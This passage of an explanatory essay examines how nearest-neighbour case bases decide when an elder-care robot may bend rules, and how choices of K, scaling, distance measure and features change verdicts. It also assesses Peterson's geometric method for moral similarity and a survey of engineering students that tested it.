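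If the program settled such ties by storage order, the robot's conduct would depend on which case somebody entered first. Letting both tied cases vote is better, and gives 7.86 against 6.78, so the robot stays out. A query at exactly 15.5 minutes is plausible because the simulation moves in half-minute steps.

The verdict can also depend on K. For the original 17-minute query, going in is unacceptable if K is 1 or 2, acceptable if K is 3, unacceptable if K is 4 (by 7.5 to 7.33), and acceptable if K is 5 (by 8.90 to 7.5). The case base is most useful to the robot for close questions like this one, since the rules already handle the easy ones.

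Increasing K smooths out mistakes in individual cases, but it loses fine distinctions and brings in cases that are less and less relevant to the query. It also favours the more common verdict. This is a particular problem for rule bending, because a good rule gives the right answer most of the time, so cases that justify breaking it are a minority. In the six medication cases, recording the incident is acceptable in only two, so "acceptable" could never win a vote among five equally weighted neighbours.

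Ramanayake and Nallur give no reason for setting K to 3 in the bathroom paper. The usual way to choose K is to remove one case at a time, predict its verdict from the remaining cases and see which K gives the most correct predictions. With a few dozen cases, though, the best and second-best values may differ by only one or two correct predictions, which could easily be luck. Three is a reasonable default for a small case base, but it would be worth checking how many verdicts change when K is 1 or 5 and asking the expert about those.

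### Queries far from every stored case

The program always finds K nearest cases, even if none is close to the query. Suppose one query's three nearest cases are at distances of 0.25, 0.3 and 0.4, and another's are at 2.5, 3 and 4, with the same verdicts in the same order. If votes are weighted by inverse distance, each weight in the second vote is a tenth of its counterpart in the first, so the shares of the vote and the verdict are the same. A reader can't tell from the verdict alone that the second query is unlike anything the expert has judged.

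This will happen often in a small case base, especially for unusual situations. Ramanayake and Nallur report that performance in unknown scenarios improved as they added scenarios to the case base, but that generalisation between dilemmas was limited and worked better for some dilemmas than others. This is to be expected, since a hundred verdicts about bathroom doors provide almost no cases similar to a skipped insulin dose, yet the program will still find three neighbours for it.

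To avoid verdicts based on distant cases, the designer can set a maximum distance and have the program return "no verdict" if the nearest case lies beyond it. A stricter version requires all three neighbours to be within the limit. This prevents a distant third case from breaking a tie, but it leaves more queries unanswered, including some with one very good match. It may be better to count only the neighbours within the limit, and to return "no verdict" if there are none or if they are tied.

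Removing cases one at a time also helps the designer set the limit, which requires some evidence of the distance at which predictions start to fail. Different behaviours may need different limits. A carer might let a robot record a missed tablet on the basis of a loosely similar case, but want a much closer one before the robot enters a bathroom against orders.

The designer also has to decide what the robot does when it has no verdict. The robot should contact a carer rather than fall back on the rules, because the rule in the bathroom dilemma keeps it outside indefinitely, which could leave someone on the floor. The carer's decision can become a new case, which makes the same gap less likely next time. A distance limit wouldn't have prevented the mistake in the worked example, where all three neighbours were close.

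### Explaining a verdict by its cases

The system records the cases that influenced each verdict and their distances. Ramanayake and Nallur point out that this helps a person adjust the case base when a behaviour is wrong. In the worked example, the record would list an identical case with the verdict "unacceptable" at a distance of 0, and two "acceptable" cases at 0.25 and 0.3. A carer who read it would immediately notice that the program's verdict went against an exact match. A comparable mistake would be much harder to find in a neural network, where the influence of each example is spread over many thousands of numbers.

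The record would be more useful if it also described how each stored case differs from the new one, such as "the same length of stay, but one past emergency", because a distance of 0.25 doesn't show what differs. It could also include cases that just missed the vote, such as the 5-minute case, which would have reversed the verdict if added. The program could also test which cases were decisive by removing each in turn and voting again. Here, removing either of the "acceptable" cases reverses the verdict, because the 5-minute case takes its place.

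Even a complete record may not justify the verdict. If the resident's daughter asks why the robot went in on her mother, she wants to know what made it right to go in this time. Telling her that the situation resembled two others in which going in was acceptable doesn't answer her question. Resemblance helps only if the new situation shares whatever made the earlier verdicts right, but the distance combines every listed feature, whether or not the expert cared about it.

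One can reply that the program offers more than resemblance, because it also returns the stored intention. "The robot went in for your mother's wellbeing" is at least the right kind of answer, because it gives the daughter a value to weigh against her mother's privacy and lets her object that the robot's priorities were wrong. Consistency also has some value, since a carer who checked on one resident but not on another in the same circumstances would owe somebody an explanation.

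The consistency argument is strong for an exact match and gets weaker with distance, because any difference between the cases might explain a different verdict. The intention is only part of a reason. It leaves out which facts put the resident's wellbeing at risk and why they outweighed her instruction, and it can be copied to a situation where those facts are missing. In the worked example, the carer approved of going in once because of a past emergency and once because the stay had reached 26 minutes. The resident in the query has had no emergencies and has been gone for 17 minutes, so neither ground applies, but the program still copies "wellbeing" from both cases.

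So the objection seems right about justification, although it matters less if the aim is only to predict what the carer would say. Ramanayake and Nallur also tested explanations on care workers and older adults, in a study where a person controlled the robot behind the scenes. The participants were highly satisfied with the explanations, which had less effect on their trust in the robot. But the system's explanations include the context and the rules as well as the expert opinion, so the participants' satisfaction isn't evidence that a list of similar cases would be enough.

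The expert could supply the missing part of the reason. When a carer judges a case, the designer could ask her which facts the verdict depended on and store them with the intention, for example "wellbeing, because of the past emergency". Before using that case, the program would check whether the query also has a past emergency. This would take more of the carer's time, and she may not always know which facts led to her verdict. But in the worked example it would have removed both misleading votes and kept the robot outside.

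## How features, scales and distance measures change the verdict

In the worked example, the robot got permission to enter the bathroom when the designer divided minutes by 30 and past emergencies by 4. If the designer had divided past emergencies by 2, with the same resident, cases and carer's opinions, the 17-minute case with one past emergency would have been 0.5 from the query instead of 0.25. The 5-minute case would have replaced it among the three nearest, and the vote would have kept the robot outside by 7.5 to 3.33.

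Ramanayake and Nallur specify neither a scaling nor a distance measure, so it is hard to know how many of their robots' verdicts depend on these choices. There are only six medication cases, so a reader could try several scalings and distance measures by hand.

### One query in the six-case table

The query is whether the robot may merely record a missed dose when the resident has missed none before and the medicine is slightly more important than a painkiller. A pharmacist rates the medicine's impact at 0.4, on a scale where low is 0, medium is 1 and high is 2. The expert accepted recording in the cases with low-impact medicines (cases 1 and 4) and rejected it in the other four, but never judged a case in between.

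The table shows the results for this query under five descriptions, using straight-line distance and K = 3. "A" means the expert called recording acceptable and "U" unacceptable.

| Features and scaling | Three nearest cases, with distances | Simple majority | Inverse-distance voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact ÷ 2, missed doses ÷ 2 | Case 1 (0.20, A), case 2 (0.30, U), case 3 (0.80, U) | Unacceptable | Acceptable, 5 to 4.58 |
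| Impact ÷ 2, missed doses ÷ 3 | Case 1 (0.20, A), case 2 (0.30, U), case 4 (0.70, A) | Acceptable | Acceptable, 6.44 to 3.33 |
| Impact ÷ 2, missed doses ÷ 10 | Case 1 (0.20, A), case 4 (0.28, A), case 2 (0.30, U) | Acceptable | Acceptable, 8.54 to 3.33 |
| Wellbeing score only (about −0.66 for the query) | Case 4 (0.11, A), case 1 (0.14, A), case 2 (0.16, U) | Acceptable | Acceptable, 16.23 to 6.25 |
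| Impact ÷ 2, missed doses ÷ 2, wellbeing score ÷ 0.46 | Case 1 (0.36, A), case 2 (0.46, U), case 3 (1.05, U) | Unacceptable | Unacceptable, 3.13 to 2.75 |

The first row shows the result of dividing each feature by its observed range, the difference between its largest and smallest stored values. Most programmers would probably try this first. The two ways of voting give different verdicts here because case 1 is the closest match, but cases 2 and 3 outnumber it.

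The next two rows change only how much a missed dose counts. Case 4 is about a painkiller that the resident has missed twice, so it gets closer to the query as missed doses count for less. In the second row, case 4 is already close enough to replace case 3, which changes the majority.

### Choosing a scale

A designer may make the change from the first row to the second without noticing. Suppose the expert judges a seventh case, in which a resident has missed insulin three times, and says to alert a care worker. This case is too unlike the query to get a vote, but it increases the observed range of missed doses from 2 to 3. The program now divides by 3, and the simple majority on a nearly harmless medicine changes from unacceptable to acceptable.

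Range scaling is sensitive to extreme values. Alternatives include standard-deviation scaling, which measures how many standard deviations a value is from the average, and robust scaling, which subtracts the median and divides by the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the data). *Unbiased mixed variables distance* (van de Velden, Iodice D'Enza and colleagues, 2024) compared these methods and found that the choice strongly affected how much influence a feature had. The comparison used simulated features with different distributions and calculated the average difference between two observations after scaling. With samples of 50, range scaling gave 0.35 for an evenly spread feature and 0.17 for a skewed one, in which most values are small and a few are large. Standard-deviation scaling gave 1.16 and 0.82, and robust scaling gave 0.69 and 1.57.

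A skewed feature has about half the influence of an evenly spread one under range scaling, and more than twice the influence under robust scaling. Past emergencies and missed doses are probably skewed, because most residents have few of either. Robust scaling can also fail on such features. If more than three quarters of the cases have no past emergencies, the interquartile range is zero and the program can't divide by it.

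Van de Velden and colleagues propose dividing each feature's differences by their average, so that all features contribute equally on average. For the medication query, this gives the same two verdicts as the first row of the table. They intend the method for exploring unfamiliar data, where equal influence is a reasonable default. It's less reasonable when an available expert thinks some features matter more than others.

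A better way to set the scale is to treat it as an exchange rate between minutes of silence and past emergencies, and to ask the carer for that rate. Dividing minutes by 30 and emergencies by 4 makes one past emergency equivalent to 7.5 minutes, and dividing emergencies by 2 instead makes it equivalent to 15. A carer may not have an opinion about divisors, but she can say roughly how much longer a resident with no past emergencies would have to be silent to worry her as much as a resident who has had one. Adding an extreme case doesn't change her answer.

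### One large difference or several small ones

Once the features are on a common scale, the program has to combine their differences into one distance. If the absolute differences on n features are d₁, d₂, …, dₙ, the three usual measures are:

- Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance used so far: √(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²)
- Manhattan distance, the sum of the differences: d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ
- Maximum distance, also called Chebyshev distance: the largest of d₁, d₂, …, dₙ

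Suppose one stored bathroom case differs from the query only in the length of the stay, which was 18 minutes longer, or 0.6 after dividing by 30. In another case the stay was 10.5 minutes longer and the resident's health score was 0.35 lower, so it differs by 0.35 on each of two features. The first case is nearer by Manhattan distance, at 0.6 against 0.7. The second is nearer by Euclidean distance, at 0.49 against 0.6, and by maximum distance, at 0.35 against 0.6.

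All three are Minkowski distances, which raise each difference to a power p, add the results and take the p-th root. Manhattan distance has p = 1, Euclidean distance has p = 2, and maximum distance is the limit as p grows. Cunningham and Delany (2020), in *k-Nearest Neighbour Classifiers*, explain that a larger p gives more weight to the features on which two cases differ most. In the bathroom example, the order of the two cases reverses at about p = 1.3.

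The designer's choice of p is therefore a position on whether one large difference matters more than several small ones. A carer could reasonably think that a very long stay is a different kind of situation, however similar everything else is. She could also reasonably think that a slightly long stay, slightly poor health and a fall last year together change the situation as much as a very long stay would. The second view fits Manhattan distance better, because small differences add up more slowly under Euclidean distance. Three differences of 0.3 give a Manhattan distance of 0.9 but a Euclidean distance of only 0.52.

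The distance measure can also change the medication verdict. When the program divides missed doses by 3, case 4 is 0.70 from the query by Euclidean distance but 0.87 by Manhattan distance, which makes it farther away than case 3. The simple majority verdict is then acceptable with Euclidean distance and unacceptable with Manhattan distance.

Convention is little help in choosing a distance measure. *Combining Minkowski and Chebyshev* (2021) describes Euclidean distance as the most common choice for nearest-neighbour models but says other measures sometimes perform better. *Distance and Similarity Measures Effect on the Performance of K-Nearest Neighbor Classifier* (2017) reviews 54 measures. Results on other kinds of data can't show how a particular carer combines small worries, so the best evidence is her own verdicts on cases that differ in each way.

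None of the three formulas considers whether a difference makes a case more or less worrying. A stay that is five minutes longer is more worrying, but better health makes it less so. A carer might let the two cancel out, but the program counts both as differences and places the stored case further from the new one.

### Counting the same fact twice

The utilities in the robot's feature vector come from formulas whose inputs include other features, such as past emergencies. If a and b are the differences on two features and u is the resulting difference in a utility computed from them, the squared Euclidean distance changes from a² + b² to

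d² = a² + b² + u²

Near the query, a utility usually changes roughly in proportion to its inputs, so u ≈ ra + sb, where r and s measure how strongly it responds to each. Substituting this gives

d² ≈ (1 + r²)a² + (1 + s²)b² + 2rs·ab

The first two terms show the double counting. Each feature now has a weight above 1, and the features that affect the utility most gain the most weight. The last term is positive when both differences change wellbeing in the same direction, as when a longer stay and worse health both lower it, and the two differences then count for more together. If one difference raises wellbeing and the other lowers it, the term is negative and they partly cancel. Including the utility therefore takes some account of direction, which the plain formula ignores, provided that the designers' formula is right about whether each feature raises or lowers wellbeing.

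In the bathroom robot, the size of the extra term from the wellbeing score also depends on the situation. If two residents differ only in that one has had three emergencies and the other none, their squared distance is 0.56 when emergencies are divided by 4. The wellbeing score adds nothing to this after 15 minutes, when both residents score zero, but it adds 0.26 after 17 minutes and 0.44 after 20. This increase seems right, since a history of emergencies matters more the longer the silence lasts. But the score also adds 0.44 after 10 minutes, when neither resident is overdue.

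The last row of the medication table shows the effect on a verdict. The wellbeing score depends on impact and missed doses, so adding it gives the program no new facts about the query. It still reverses the inverse-distance vote from acceptable to unacceptable, because it increases the distance to case 1 by a larger proportion than the distances to cases 2 and 3. The reversal depends on case 3 taking third place at 1.046, just ahead of case 4 at 1.048. If the query's wellbeing score were −0.65 instead of −0.66, case 4 would be third and both ways of voting would give "acceptable".

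Mahalanobis distance is a standard correction for overlapping features. It uses the correlations among the features to give less weight to differences that follow the usual pattern and more to those that go against it. If wellbeing normally falls as impact rises, a case with higher impact and lower wellbeing no longer counts as different in two separate ways. But the program has to estimate the correlations from the case base, and ten features have 45 pairwise correlations and ten variances, too many to estimate well from a few dozen cases. A single correlation also can't describe a formula whose slope changes as the robot waits.

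It would be simpler to leave the utilities out of the distance and keep the raw features. A robot designed this way would still use the utilities, because the governor calculates them anyway and takes them into account outside the case base. The only description that should be ruled out is the wellbeing score alone, because it can hide how important a medicine is, as case 4 showed.

### Behaviour as a feature or as a filter

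Behaviour is a category, so the program can't subtract one behaviour from another as it subtracts minutes. The basic formula for mixed data in Cunningham and Delany counts 0 if two categories match and 1 if they don't, and adds this to the numerical differences. Gower's distance, a popular measure from 1971, does much the same but divides each numerical difference by the feature's range.

These formulas give categorical features more weight than numerical ones. *Hybrid Density- and Partition-based Clustering Algorithm for Data with Mixed-type Variables* (2019) notes that a categorical difference is always either the smallest or the largest possible, while most numerical differences fall in between. If three behaviours are equally common, two randomly chosen cases differ on behaviour by 0.67 on average, about four times the 0.17 that van de Velden and colleagues found for a skewed numerical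 variable after range scaling.

This is a flaw for most purposes, but a moral case base needs behaviour to count heavily. However, behaviour's influence shrinks as the vector gets longer. With one-hot encoding, a different behaviour adds 2 to the squared Euclidean distance. If a numerical feature's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the squared difference between two unrelated cases averages 1/6, so twelve such features add as much, on average, as a change of behaviour.

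Suppose the vector has twelve numerical features and the query is whether the robot may go into the bathroom. The carer has judged going in three times, each in a situation that differs from this one by 0.45 on every feature, so each of these cases is 1.56 away. She has also judged staying outside acceptable in exactly this situation, and that case is 1.41 away. Because it is the nearest case, her approval of staying outside counts more than any other single case towards a verdict that going in is acceptable.

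The computed utilities make this less likely for some behaviours. After 17 minutes, staying outside and going in differ by 1.7 on autonomy and 0.82 on wellbeing. If the utilities are unscaled, this raises the distance between the two behaviours from 1.41 to 2.36. Staying outside and going to charge have the same utilities, so they remain 1.41 apart.

Filtering cases by behaviour, so that only those about the same behaviour can vote, solves the problem for vectors of any length. Chen, Arkin and colleagues use a similar filter for a different purpose in *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*. Their robot helps an older adult practise sorting pills and has to decide whether to give false encouragement. Someone first chooses an ethical framework, such as utilitarianism, Kantian ethics or the ethics of care, and the program then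 searches only that framework's cases for the most similar one.

A filter needs both approvals and refusals for each behaviour. If the designer stored only what the expert recommended in the six medication situations, every stored verdict would be "acceptable". A query about recording would then be compared with two approvals and no refusals, so the answer would always be yes, even for insulin. Treating behaviour as a feature wouldn't help, because all six stored verdicts would still be approvals.

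Other distance measures compare categories by degree. *Improved Heterogeneous Distance Functions*, by Wilson and Martinez, builds on the value difference metric, which treats two categories as similar if they tend to go with the same labels. They tested three extended versions on 48 applications, and these were more accurate on average than three earlier measures on data that mixed categories with numbers. The metric could work well for a category such as the type of medicine, but it's risky for behaviour. If an expert approved recording in three of six situations and alerting in the other three, both would have a 50% approval rate and the distance between them would be zero, even though she never approved both in the same situation.

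### Irrelevant features and long vectors

Suppose someone adds the robot's battery level to the medication cases because the data are available. The battery is at 93% in the query, 20% in case 1, 90% in case 2 and 93% in case 3. With both original features divided by 2 and the battery level by 100, case 1's distance from the query rises from 0.20 to 0.76, while the distances of cases 2 and 3 barely change. The verdict under inverse-distance voting is now that recording is unacceptable, by 4.57 to 1.32, because the robot's battery was low when the expert judged the painkiller case.

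The program cannot detect this mistake. *Rule-based Machine Learning Methods for Functional Prediction* identifies this as a major problem with nearest-neighbour methods, which can't themselves determine which features deserve more weight. Cunningham and Delany contrast them with decision trees, which apply a series of tests to a case and often leave some features out. In a nearest-neighbour model, every feature in the vector affects every distance unless the designer removes it or gives it a weight of zero.

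Whether a feature is relevant can also depend on the other features. *Case-Based Similarity for Social Robots*, by Skillicorn, Billingsley and colleagues, gives the example of the weather, which is mostly irrelevant to a robot indoors but may be critical outdoors. The importance of battery level also varies in the bathroom dilemma. The difference between 93% and 60% means almost nothing, but the difference between 35% and 2% may determine whether the robot can help at all, so no single weight suits both comparisons. A designer can partly fix this by replacing the percentage with a more meaningful feature, such as whether the robot has enough charge for the next hour.

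Long vectors cause problems even if every feature is relevant, because Euclidean distance grows with the number of features that differ. If two cases differ by 0.1 on every feature, the distance between them is 0.14 with two features, 0.32 with ten and 0.45 with twenty. The limits below which the robots stop increasing a case's weight, 0.2 and 0.1, are therefore stricter for longer vectors. With twenty features, a case that nearly matches the query on every feature could be too far away to get the full weight.

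Adding features also makes distances more alike, because two unrelated cases differ a lot on some features and little on others, and these differences average out over many features. Cunningham and Delany illustrate this with similarity scores for objects described by 5 and by 20 features, and the scores vary less with 20. The nearest case is then hardly nearer than the rest, so inverse-distance voting becomes close to equal voting and the choice of neighbours depends more on chance. A longer description of the resident can therefore make the program's choice of cases worse, even if it adds information.

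### Learning the weights from the expert's verdicts

If the expert can't say how much each feature should count, the program can try to infer it from her verdicts. It gives each feature a weight w, so the distance becomes √(w₁d₁² + w₂d₂² + … + wₙdₙ²), and then searches for weights that make the model predict well. The usual test, as with the choice of K, is to remove one case at a time, predict its verdict from the remaining cases, and count the correct predictions. Giving a feature a weight of zero removes it from the model, which is called feature selection.

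The six medication cases show how much the model's accuracy can depend on how the features are scaled. With K = 1 and both features divided by 2, the model gets cases 1 and 4 wrong, because the nearest neighbour of each low-impact case is the medium-impact case with the same number of missed doses. It gets cases 3 and 6 right, while cases 2 and 5 each have two equally near neighbours with opposite verdicts. If the program instead divides missed doses by more than 4, which gives them less weight, each case's nearest neighbour is the other case with the same impact, and the model gets all six right.

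The learned weights correctly reflect that these six verdicts depend only on impact. But the score is perfect whether the divisor is 5 or a million, so the verdicts don't determine whether missed doses matter a little or not at all. The choice of divisor will matter when the expert judges more cases. If she says the robot mustn't merely record a tenth missed painkiller, a divisor of a million puts this new case in practically the same place as case 1, so her refusal also counts fully against merely recording a first missed painkiller.

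A small case base also makes it easy to mistake chance for relevance. If a designer adds ten random yes-or-no features, there is a 27% chance that at least one of them matches all six verdicts or is the opposite every time. With 20 cases, a perfect match is very unlikely, but there is still about a one in three chance that at least one of the ten agrees or disagrees with the verdict in 15 or more cases. A program searching for good weights would give that feature more weight.

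Trying more feature subsets raises the risk of overfitting, which means fitting accidents of the stored cases that won't recur in new ones. Ten features have 1,023 non-empty subsets, and the best of 1,023 scores on a few dozen cases is likely to owe a lot to luck. The common shortcuts are to start with no features and add the most helpful one each time, or to start with all of them and remove the least helpful. These shortcuts can miss the best subset, but Cunningham and Delany pass on a warning that more intensive searches are more likely to overfit.

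With a few dozen cases, it is probably better to let the expert set the weights and use her verdicts to check them. A designer can ask her which features to ignore, get a few exchange rates between features, such as minutes and emergencies, and compare two or three candidate settings. The designer can also ask which of two old cases is more like a new one, since her answers are direct evidence about similarity and her verdicts are only indirect. Some cases should be kept out of this process for testing, because a score on cases that helped to choose the weights will overstate the model's accuracy.

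### Testing how much the choices matter

Even after careful work, several settings will remain defensible. The designer can then run the same query under all of them and report how often the verdict changes. For the medication query, agreement across settings matters more than precision in any one of them. The designer could divide missed doses by 2, 3 or 10, use Euclidean or Manhattan distance, and set K to 1, 3 or 5. This gives 18 combinations, six for each K. The table shows how many of the six make recording acceptable.

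| Query and voting method | K = 1 | K = 3 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact 0.4, simple majority | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Impact 0.4, inverse-distance voting | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Impact 0.45, inverse-distance voting | 6 | 3 | 0 |

With a simple majority, the verdict is "acceptable" in 9 of the 18 combinations of settings. Inverse-distance voting gives "acceptable" in all 18. However, the pharmacist who rated the medicine at 0.4 could easily have said 0.45, and inverse-distance voting would then also split 9 to 9. The test should therefore vary any uncertain facts about the query as well as the model's settings.

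The designer should list the settings before seeing the results and include only those that someone could seriously defend. Otherwise, the designer could make a verdict look fragile by adding absurd scales, or robust by adding near-copies of one setting. For a whole case base, the most useful figure is the share of realistic queries whose verdict changes under at least one setting, reported separately for each behaviour. A low share suggests that the choice of settings matters little, but it doesn't show that the verdicts are right, since any feature missing from the model is missing under every setting.

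The robot could run the same test while it works, because a few dozen distances take almost no time to compute. If the settings give different verdicts, it can ask a carer, as it would when no stored case is close enough. In the medication example, if the expert judged a medicine with an impact of 0.45, all 18 combinations would then give the same verdict on that medicine, whichever way she decided.

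## Whether moral similarity can be measured as distance

Even with well-chosen features and weights, a short distance between two cases matters only if it gives the robot some reason to treat them alike. The argument that it does runs roughly as follows:

1. People should treat like cases alike.
2. Moral likeness comes in degrees.
3. Distances can represent these degrees.
4. Therefore, the nearest case that someone has already judged should guide the judgement of a new one.

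### From like cases to the nearest case

The rule that like cases should be treated alike comes from Aristotle, and few people reject it. Verheyen and Peterson (2020), in *Can we Use Conceptual Spaces to Model Moral Principles?*, give a strict version in which a principle that applies to one case also applies to any case that is fully similar to it in every morally relevant respect. This version is of little use to a robot, because a new case nearly always differs from every stored case in some way that might matter.

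The rule fails if it is extended to cases that are only nearly alike. Suppose the robot should always treat two bathroom stays the same way if they differ by half a minute. It should stay out after 2 minutes, so it should also stay out after 2.5, and after 48 such steps, it should stay out after 26. The right verdict has to change somewhere, and wherever it changes, two nearly identical cases get different treatment.

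The nearest-case rule avoids this problem because it only compares degrees of similarity. If the carer refused entry at 17 minutes and approved it at 26, and everything else is equal, the rule treats a stay of 20 minutes like the first case and a stay of 23 minutes like the second, with the border at 21.5. Aristotle's rule that like cases be treated alike doesn't require this border, since a carer who changes her verdict at 18 or 25 minutes can follow it just as consistently. The halfway point is a guess about cases nobody has judged, and the robot should stop using it as soon as the carer judges one of them.

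It's also plausible that moral similarity comes in degrees. A silence of 20 minutes is more like one of 17 than one of 5. Comparison is harder when cases differ in more than one way. To decide whether a 17-minute silence with no earlier fall is more like a 17-minute silence after a fall last year or a 22-minute silence with no fall, a carer has to judge how many minutes matter as much as a fall. She may be able to do that, but she may have no way to weigh minutes against broken promises. The formula ranks the cases anyway, because any distance is greater than, less than or equal to any other.

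### Peterson's geometric method

Martin Peterson, a philosopher, developed an explicitly geometric form of the argument in his book *The Ethics of Technology* (2017). He proposes five principles for judging technologies. Each gives a condition that a technological intervention has to meet to be morally right:

- **Cost-benefit:** its surplus of benefits over costs is greater than that of every alternative.
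- **Precautionary:** it includes reasonable precautions against threats that are uncertain but not negligible.
- **Sustainability:** it doesn't significantly deplete natural, social or economic resources in the long term.
- **Autonomy:** it doesn't reduce the independence, self-governance or freedom of the people affected.
- **Fairness:** it doesn't lead to unfair inequalities among them.

The method determines which principle to use in a given case. *Martin Peterson* (Lokhorst, 2018), a review of the book, quotes the method's four steps. One first picks paradigm cases and finds the principle that best explains the settled answer in each. One then compares all the cases, including the unsettled ones, for moral similarity. Finally, one treats the cases as points in a space and divides it into regions around the paradigm cases.

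The result is a Voronoi tessellation, in which each region contains all the points that are nearer to its own paradigm case than to any other. If the paradigm cases are p₁, p₂, …, pₙ and d is the distance, the region around pᵢ, including its borders, is

Rᵢ = {x : d(x, pᵢ) ≤ d(x, pⱼ) for every j}

A nearest-neighbour model with K = 1 divides its space in the same way, except that every stored case has its own region and each region has a verdict.

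Each region in Peterson's model corresponds to a moral principle. One of his paradigm cases for autonomy is internet censorship in China. If a new case is nearest to that one, the method selects the autonomy principle, but somebody still has to decide whether the intervention reduces anyone's freedom. Introducing a censorship scheme and abolishing one could both fall in the autonomy region, even though only the first violates the principle. In the bathroom example, this would be like retrieving the intention without the acceptability, so the robot would learn that a 17-minute silence is mainly a matter of wellbeing, but not whether to go in.

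This makes the method less automatic, but a person applying the wellbeing principle has to look at the facts again, whereas a program just copies the old verdict.

Peterson also wants one principle to settle each case where possible, with no weight on the others. In a review also titled *The Ethics of Technology*, Shea (2019) doubts that this removes the need to weigh principles against each other, because he finds that the weighing returns in other forms, including disagreements about which paradigm case is most similar. The bathroom dilemma has the same difficulty, since a carer can't decide whether it is more like a typical privacy case or a typical emergency without deciding how much the resident's privacy and safety matter here, which was the original question.

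Some principles have more than one paradigm case, so their regions can overlap. Peterson holds that an act in an overlap may be both right and wrong to some degree.

One can locate a paradigm case either by having a direct reason to think a case is typical or by averaging the positions of several cases to which the principle clearly applies. Averaging is risky if the cases are unevenly spread. With refusals at 5 and 17 minutes and an approval at 26, the average refusal is at 11, and the border is halfway between 11 and 26, at 18.5. If the carer adds two obvious refusals, at 1 and 2 minutes, the average falls to 6.25 and the border to about 16, which puts her refusal at 17 minutes on the approval side. A model that keeps every case separate, with K = 1, avoids this problem because easy cases far from the border don't move it.

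### A survey of engineering students

Verheyen and Peterson tested whether people's similarity judgements produce regions of this kind. In their survey, 475 students on a compulsory engineering ethics course at Texas A&M University read ten cases of about 100 to 200 words, two for each principle. The two cases for each principle had little in common on the surface. For autonomy, one was about censorship in China and the other about a Texas law that stopped the city of Denton from banning fracking.

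The students chose a principle for each case, or "none". They also rated all 45 pairs from 1 to 7 for how similar they were "from a moral point of view". The instructions were to ignore accidental factual, physical or historical similarities, but they didn't specify which moral characteristics to compare. One group chose the principles first and the other rated the similarities first. After removing students who failed an attention check, didn't understand the instructions or admitted making too little effort, Verheyen and Peterson had 173 in the first group and 219 in the second.

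They averaged the ratings for each pair and subtracted the average from 8, so that a higher number meant less similarity. They then used multidimensional scaling, which starts from a table of dissimilarities and looks for an arrangement of points whose distances match the table as closely as possible. The method resembles reconstructing a map from a list of distances between cities. A measure called stress shows how badly the map fits:

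stress = √(Σ(δ − d)² / Σd²)

Here δ is the rated dissimilarity of a pair after the best linear rescaling, d is its distance on the map, and the sums cover all 45 pairs. Even a map made from random numbers fits to some degree, so Verheyen and Peterson compared their results with 10,000 random tables. They set a threshold three standard deviations below the average for those tables.

| Dimensions | Stress, principles first | Stress, similarity first | Average for random tables | Threshold |
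|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.155 | 0.167 | 0.235 | 0.174 |
| 3 | 0.088 | 0.088 | 0.140 | 0.092 |

The maps fit better than random ones but only narrowly passed the threshold. They also passed a second test, which shuffled the students' own ratings among the pairs. In three dimensions, the two cases for each principle were close together, and the map had five separate regions. In two dimensions, the regions for autonomy and fairness overlapped. The group that rated similarity first produced much the same map as the other group, so the students didn't need to see the list of principles to group the cases this way.

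The structure is mostly local. When Verheyen and Peterson kept only one case per principle, most of the resulting data sets failed the shuffling test. The map shows clearly that the two autonomy cases belong together, but it is much less informative about whether autonomy is nearer to fairness or to precaution. This limit matters less for a nearest-neighbour model, which uses only the shortest distances. But the survey deliberately paired its cases, and a real query may have no similar case to match it.

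The survey also had no question about what would be right in each case. It shows that students tend to apply the same principle to cases they rate as similar, but not whether they would also give those cases the same verdict, which the elder-care model depends on.

### Similar in what respect?

Philosophers had objected to this kind of survey before Verheyen and Peterson ran theirs. In *The Ethics of Technology*, another review of Peterson's book, Shrader-Frechette (2017) argues that it makes no sense to ask how similar two cases are without saying in what respect. One person may compare how catastrophic the consequences are, and another how fair they are. They then mean different things by "similar", so averaging their answers means little. Lokhorst agrees, and adds a long list of virtues, from acceptance to zeal, that people might have in mind when they compare two cases. He also asks why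 there should be five principles, since four or six would divide the space just as well.

Verheyen and Peterson answer that the averages are stable. When they split the students into two halves, the averages from each half agreed almost perfectly, with a reliability of 0.99. But the average correlation between two individual students' ratings was only 0.29 in one group and 0.23 in the other. These figures are compatible, because averaging over many people removes their differences. If r is the average correlation between two people, the standard formula for the reliability of an average over n people is

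reliability = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.29 and n = 173, this gives 0.99. With n = 1 it gives 0.29.

Stable averages don't refute the objection. Suppose half of the students compare only fairness and the other half compare only how catastrophic the outcome is. If two cases are alike in fairness but not in their consequences, the first half rate their similarity 7 and the second half rate it 1. The average will be about 4 in any large random sample of the students, although none of them thinks the cases are moderately similar.

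Verheyen and Peterson also fitted a version of the map that could stretch or shrink the shared dimensions for each student. A student who ignored a dimension should have had a weight near zero on it, but the lowest weight in three dimensions was 0.76. This makes two completely separate camps unlikely and is evidence against the strongest form of the objection, that the answers have nothing in common. The students still differed in milder ways. Those who chose unexpected principles also tended to fit the shared map less well, and only 9% of students chose the expected principle in all ten cases.

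Some of the disagreement may come from carelessness. Each student rated each pair only once, and the median time for the whole survey was 26 minutes. If the same students had rated the pairs again a week later, their disagreement with each other could have been compared with their disagreement with their own earlier ratings. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the low correlation comes from different moral outlooks.

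For a model of one carer's judgement, the low correlation matters more than the high reliability, because a map averaged over hundreds of people could describe the group very well and still be a poor guide to which cases she finds alike. Small groups also give unreliable maps. When Verheyen and Peterson drew random samples of 20 students, 30% to 50% of the maps failed at least one of their tests, depending on the group and the number of dimensions. With 80 students, 1% to 14% failed.

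Shrader-Frechette also objects to the case descriptions in Peterson's earlier studies. His case about greenhouse gases mentioned only facts about sustainability, so she finds it unsurprising that most people chose the sustainability principle. The 2020 survey may have a similar weakness. Its summary of the Denton case includes the question of whether it was right to restrict the property owners' "independence, self-governance and freedom", the same three things the autonomy principle protects. The summary of the censorship case also mentions freedom. Students might have rated the two cases as similar partly because of this wording.

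The elder-care model's features and weights make explicit the respects in which it compares cases. But a feature vector leaves out even more of a case than a paragraph does, and the designer who writes it, like the writer of a paragraph, can decide in advance which cases will look alike.

### Rated distances and computed distances

Verheyen and Peterson derive distances from people's ratings, whereas Ramanayake and Nallur's program has to compute them from features its designers chose. The two kinds of distance have different weaknesses.

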